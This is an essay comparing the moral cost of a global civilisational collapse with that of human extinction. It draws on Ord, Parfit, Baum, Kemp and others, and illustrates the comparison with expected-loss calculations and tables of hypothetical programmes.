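In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the loss from a disaster is the area it removes.

Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, each as valuable as the next, and a collapse makes the first 5,000 worthless. Jehn's estimate for rebuilding today's rich countries from hunting and gathering is about that long. Then:

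share of the future lost = 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5%

Extinction would lose 100%, or 200 times as much. With Parfit's billion years, it would lose 200,000 times as much.

The result changes if some years are worth more than others. If value grew steadily from zero until a fixed end date, a 5,000-year delay would make humanity lose its last and most valuable 5,000 years, or about 1% of the total. If value doubled every 1,000 years, humanity would lose 97%. However, nothing could double every 1,000 years for a million years, since that would take 1,000 doublings. Baum and colleagues point out that if growth stops at some natural limit, a delayed civilisation eventually reaches the same level as one that was never delayed.

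A collapse might also delay the end of humanity, which would reduce the loss. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that whether it is good to speed up progress depends on whether doing so also brings forward humanity's end. A collapse would instead delay progress. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some future invention, a 5,000-year delay might postpone the end by 5,000 years, in which case nothing would be lost on this measure. If an asteroid or the brightening Sun will end humanity on a fixed date, those years can't be recovered.

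All these calculations give a year in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Some ethical theories discount the future, and even a small discount reverses the result. If each year counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the first 5,000 years contain 99.3% of all the value in the future. A 5,000-year setback would then be almost as bad as extinction.

### The people who live through it

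A loss of 0.5% sounds small only because the calculation covers such a long future. That loss could include the deaths of billions of people now alive, mostly from hunger, disease or violence. Someone who cares mainly about those people would agree with the majority in Parfit's example, since the first war kills 99% of the population.

Later generations would suffer too. If 100 million people lived without industry for 5,000 years, or 200 generations, and had a typical pre-industrial birth rate of 40 per 1,000, about 20 billion children would be born. In most pre-industrial societies that historians have studied, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. At that rate, almost 10 billion would die young, more than today's entire population. Knowledge of germs and clean water should save many of them, but people would still be poor.

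It is hard to tell whether a collapse would harm these children, because it would change who met whom and when they had children. Within a few generations, everyone alive would be someone who would otherwise never have existed. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the collapse made them worse off. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem. He is sure there is a moral objection to policies that risk a distant catastrophe, but admits that he could not find the principle that explains it.

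Baum and colleagues note that even a moral theory that values only people alive today can give some weight to the distant future, because many of those people care about it.

### If recovery is uncertain

Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, argue that research on catastrophes has focused on prevention and neglected the survivors. The survivors might stay few, recover, or eventually settle other planets and outlast the Earth. The value of the future would vary enormously between these paths, even if the same number of people survived the first year. Baum (2018) suspects that scholars of catastrophe neglect resilience partly because few come from fields that study it.

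Baum and colleagues conclude that extinction risks may not be "categorically more important" than the risk of a very severe collapse. They argue that preventing extinction should come first only if lesser catastrophes would leave the long-term future unchanged. They doubt this, mainly because survivors might never regain industry.

A small extension of the 0.5% calculation supports them. Let *p* be the chance of recovery and *L* the share of the future's value that is lost if recovery never comes:

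expected loss = 0.5% × p + L × (1 − p)

| Chance of recovery | Loss if a future without recovery is worthless | Loss if it is worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 3.5% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The 97% and 90% figures are Rodriguez's range for the chance of recovery after a severe nuclear winter, and 50% is close to Baum and colleagues' sketch for a farming society that has lost industry. Even at 97%, the 3% chance of permanent failure matters about six times as much as the 5,000-year delay. On this view, whether civilisation recovers at all is therefore much more important than whether recovery takes 1,000 years or 10,000.

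If civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering, a collapse would be about a tenth as bad as extinction. Since a global collapse could well be more than ten times as likely, preventing it might matter more. The weakest part of this estimate is *L*, the share of the future's value that would be lost without a recovery. Treating a million years of farming as worthless is harsh, given that most people who ever lived were farmers or foragers and few would have called their lives pointless. But a society without industry could not deflect an asteroid, so it might have a shorter future.

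### Would a rebuilt civilisation have better values?

A society could regain its technology but have a much worse government or morality than today's. In Ord's framework, this could matter more than the delay. If the rebuilt civilisation were permanently 1% worse, the loss would be about twice that from a 5,000-year setback. If it were permanently 1% better, the gain would outweigh the setback, and a catastrophe that killed billions would count as a net benefit, which is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone. It is also doubtful that a difference in values could last a million years.

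In his 2019 talk, Jebari asked how similar a recovered civilisation would be to one that had never collapsed. David Manheim, commenting on MichaelA's post about the talk, expects a fair amount of similarity. He argues that centuries of thought have produced no clearly better alternative to market economies and governments that respond to their people, so societies might well arrive at them again. He wouldn't be surprised if concern for people beyond one's own group were also a strong default, though he has little confidence in any of this.

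MichaelA is less hopeful about democracy, which may do well today partly because other powerful countries are democracies. If most countries were industrialised and had Soviet-style governments, they could work together to hold back the few democracies. MichaelA grants that the first democracies emerged among undemocratic neighbours, but those neighbours didn't have modern technology.

Manheim also mentions ways recovery could favour dictators. Markets are good at discovering new things, but central control may be better at building what people already know is possible. Survivors would already know that aircraft and power stations are possible. The first state to regain nuclear weapons might also be able to dominate all the others.

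MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and owed a lot to particular campaigners. If so, an industrial society rebuilt after a collapse might keep slaves. A shortage of workers after the collapse could make forced labour either less or more likely. After the Black Death, such a shortage helped English peasants win their freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied their peasants more tightly to the land.

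There are also reasons to expect better values. Survivors would inherit books that argue against slavery and torture. They would also know from experience that an industrial civilisation can fall, and this might make them more careful with dangerous technology. The rulers and institutions that had failed would be gone. In Greece, the palace states never came back, and some of the city-states that eventually replaced them became democracies, although Athens, the most famous of these, depended on slaves.

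None of this evidence is strong enough to predict whether a later civilisation's values would be better or worse. The reason to worry is that present-day societies could lose rare achievements such as legal equality for women and near-universal bans on slavery. Both are very recent, and most farming states of the past had neither.

### Kemp's objection to "potential"

Kemp objects that nobody can define humanity's potential without first choosing a set of values, and that Ord doesn't state his. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then use a "Long Reflection", which Kemp describes as a worldwide philosophical conversation lasting centuries, to decide what to do with its future. Kemp sees a paradox in having to protect humanity's potential before being able to define it.

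The paradox is not very troubling for extinction, because extinction would rule out every future that anyone might choose. We can try to prevent it without knowing which future is best, just as parents can save for a child's education without knowing what the child will study. Kemp's objection is much stronger for collapse. If a billion people farmed peacefully for a million years and never rebuilt industry, we would have to say what humanity's potential was before we could decide whether they had lost it.

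Bostrom's later definition of existential catastrophe gives a clear answer, but many people would reject it. According to Kemp, the definition includes anything that prevents humanity from stably reaching "technological maturity", meaning the greatest feasible control over nature and the highest feasible economic output. Kemp points out that deliberately limiting growth to live within the Earth's means would therefore be an existential catastrophe, however well everyone lived.

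How much is lost depends heavily on one's values, as Baum and colleagues' survey of ethical theories shows. If only average quality of life matters, a smaller population is no loss in itself. Under theories that value humanity's survival but not its size, ten million survivors would be about as good as ten billion. If preventing suffering matters most, even survival could be bad. The effect on animals matters too. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many after a life of suffering in factory farms, which a global collapse would close.

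Kemp wants researchers to separate three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how bad extinction would be, and which long-term future would be best. This would let people with different values agree on the probability of extinction in a given century. Anyone deciding what to fund would still have to answer the other two questions.

### When collapse was a relief

Kemp also questions the assumption that the end of a state is a loss for the people in it. In his Aeon essay, he points out that officials and aristocrats did most of the writing until the printing press, while ordinary people left few traces. Accounts of collapse therefore tend to describe what happened to the privileged.

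Kemp's main example is Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, where the state fell apart around 2000 BC. He cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who argues that early states had to hold much of their population in some form of bondage. Kemp writes that when the rulers fled, the peasants escaped heavy taxes, long hours in the fields, disease and slavery. Part of his evidence is that the skeletons of hunter-gatherers from the period suggest a healthier life. But those people had lived outside the state, so their skeletons provide little evidence of how peasants fared after it fell.

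Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) extends the argument to many other states, which he calls Goliaths because they rest on domination. One of his examples is that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. Height is better evidence because it reflects childhood food and health, but the population had also fallen, which left more land for each survivor. Measuring later generations also leaves out the people who died in the wars and famines.

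Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to bring the same relief. City dwellers now depend on specialists for nearly everything, and few could explain how a zip works. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, along with 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and governments have not kept track of all of it. Connected systems can also fail together. Kemp cites a 2010 study in *Nature* that found interdependent networks are more prone to random failure than isolated ones.

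A state's collapse can bring both relief and harm. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians gained independence and democracy, but the life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Kemp gives two grimmer examples. About 100,000 people died in the first year and a half after the invasion of Iraq, and the slave trade returned to Libya after its government fell in 2011. In all three cases the rest of the world was still functioning, so a global collapse would probably be much worse.

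### What to protect first

A hypothetical government can afford only one of two programmes. The first, a set of refuges, would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The second, a reserve of food and spare parts, would cut the chance of a global collapse that kills half of humanity by 1 percentage point. With these invented numbers, the choice between the programmes depends heavily on one's moral view.

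| What counts | Refuges | Food and spare parts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next million years, if recovery is certain | 0.01% of the future | 0.005% | Refuges, by 2 to 1 |
| The next million years, if recovery has a 90% chance and failure is worthless | 0.01% of the future | 0.1% | Food and spare parts, by 10 to 1 |
| Lives of people now alive | 830,000 | About 42 million | Food and spare parts, by 50 to 1 |

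Someone who shares Parfit's view and is confident of recovery would therefore concentrate on the few dangers that could kill everyone, such as engineered pandemics. Ordinary climate change would rank low, except where it makes those dangers worse.

Anyone who doubts that civilisation would recover has reason to prevent collapse as well as extinction, and to prepare help for survivors. Maher and Baum expect survivors to live in small, isolated communities without trade, so they recommend storing supplies where survivors are likely to be. For a disaster that darkens the sky, they suggest food stocks in rural highlands near the equator, such as the Andes. They also propose libraries and schools that could withstand a catastrophe.

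A person who cares most about values might protect courts, elections and a free press, which do little to prevent extinction but could determine what kind of society emerges afterwards. Kemp would start with the companies and governments that create the dangers. He argues that a small group profits from fossil fuels and has delayed climate action for decades, and that curbing its power would reduce several risks at once and make the world more equal.

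The views differ least on cutting emissions. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. Other estimates are much lower, but even a tenth as many deaths would be a strong reason to burn less coal and oil for the sake of people now alive. Lower emissions would also leave any survivors a climate closer to the one in which farming began.
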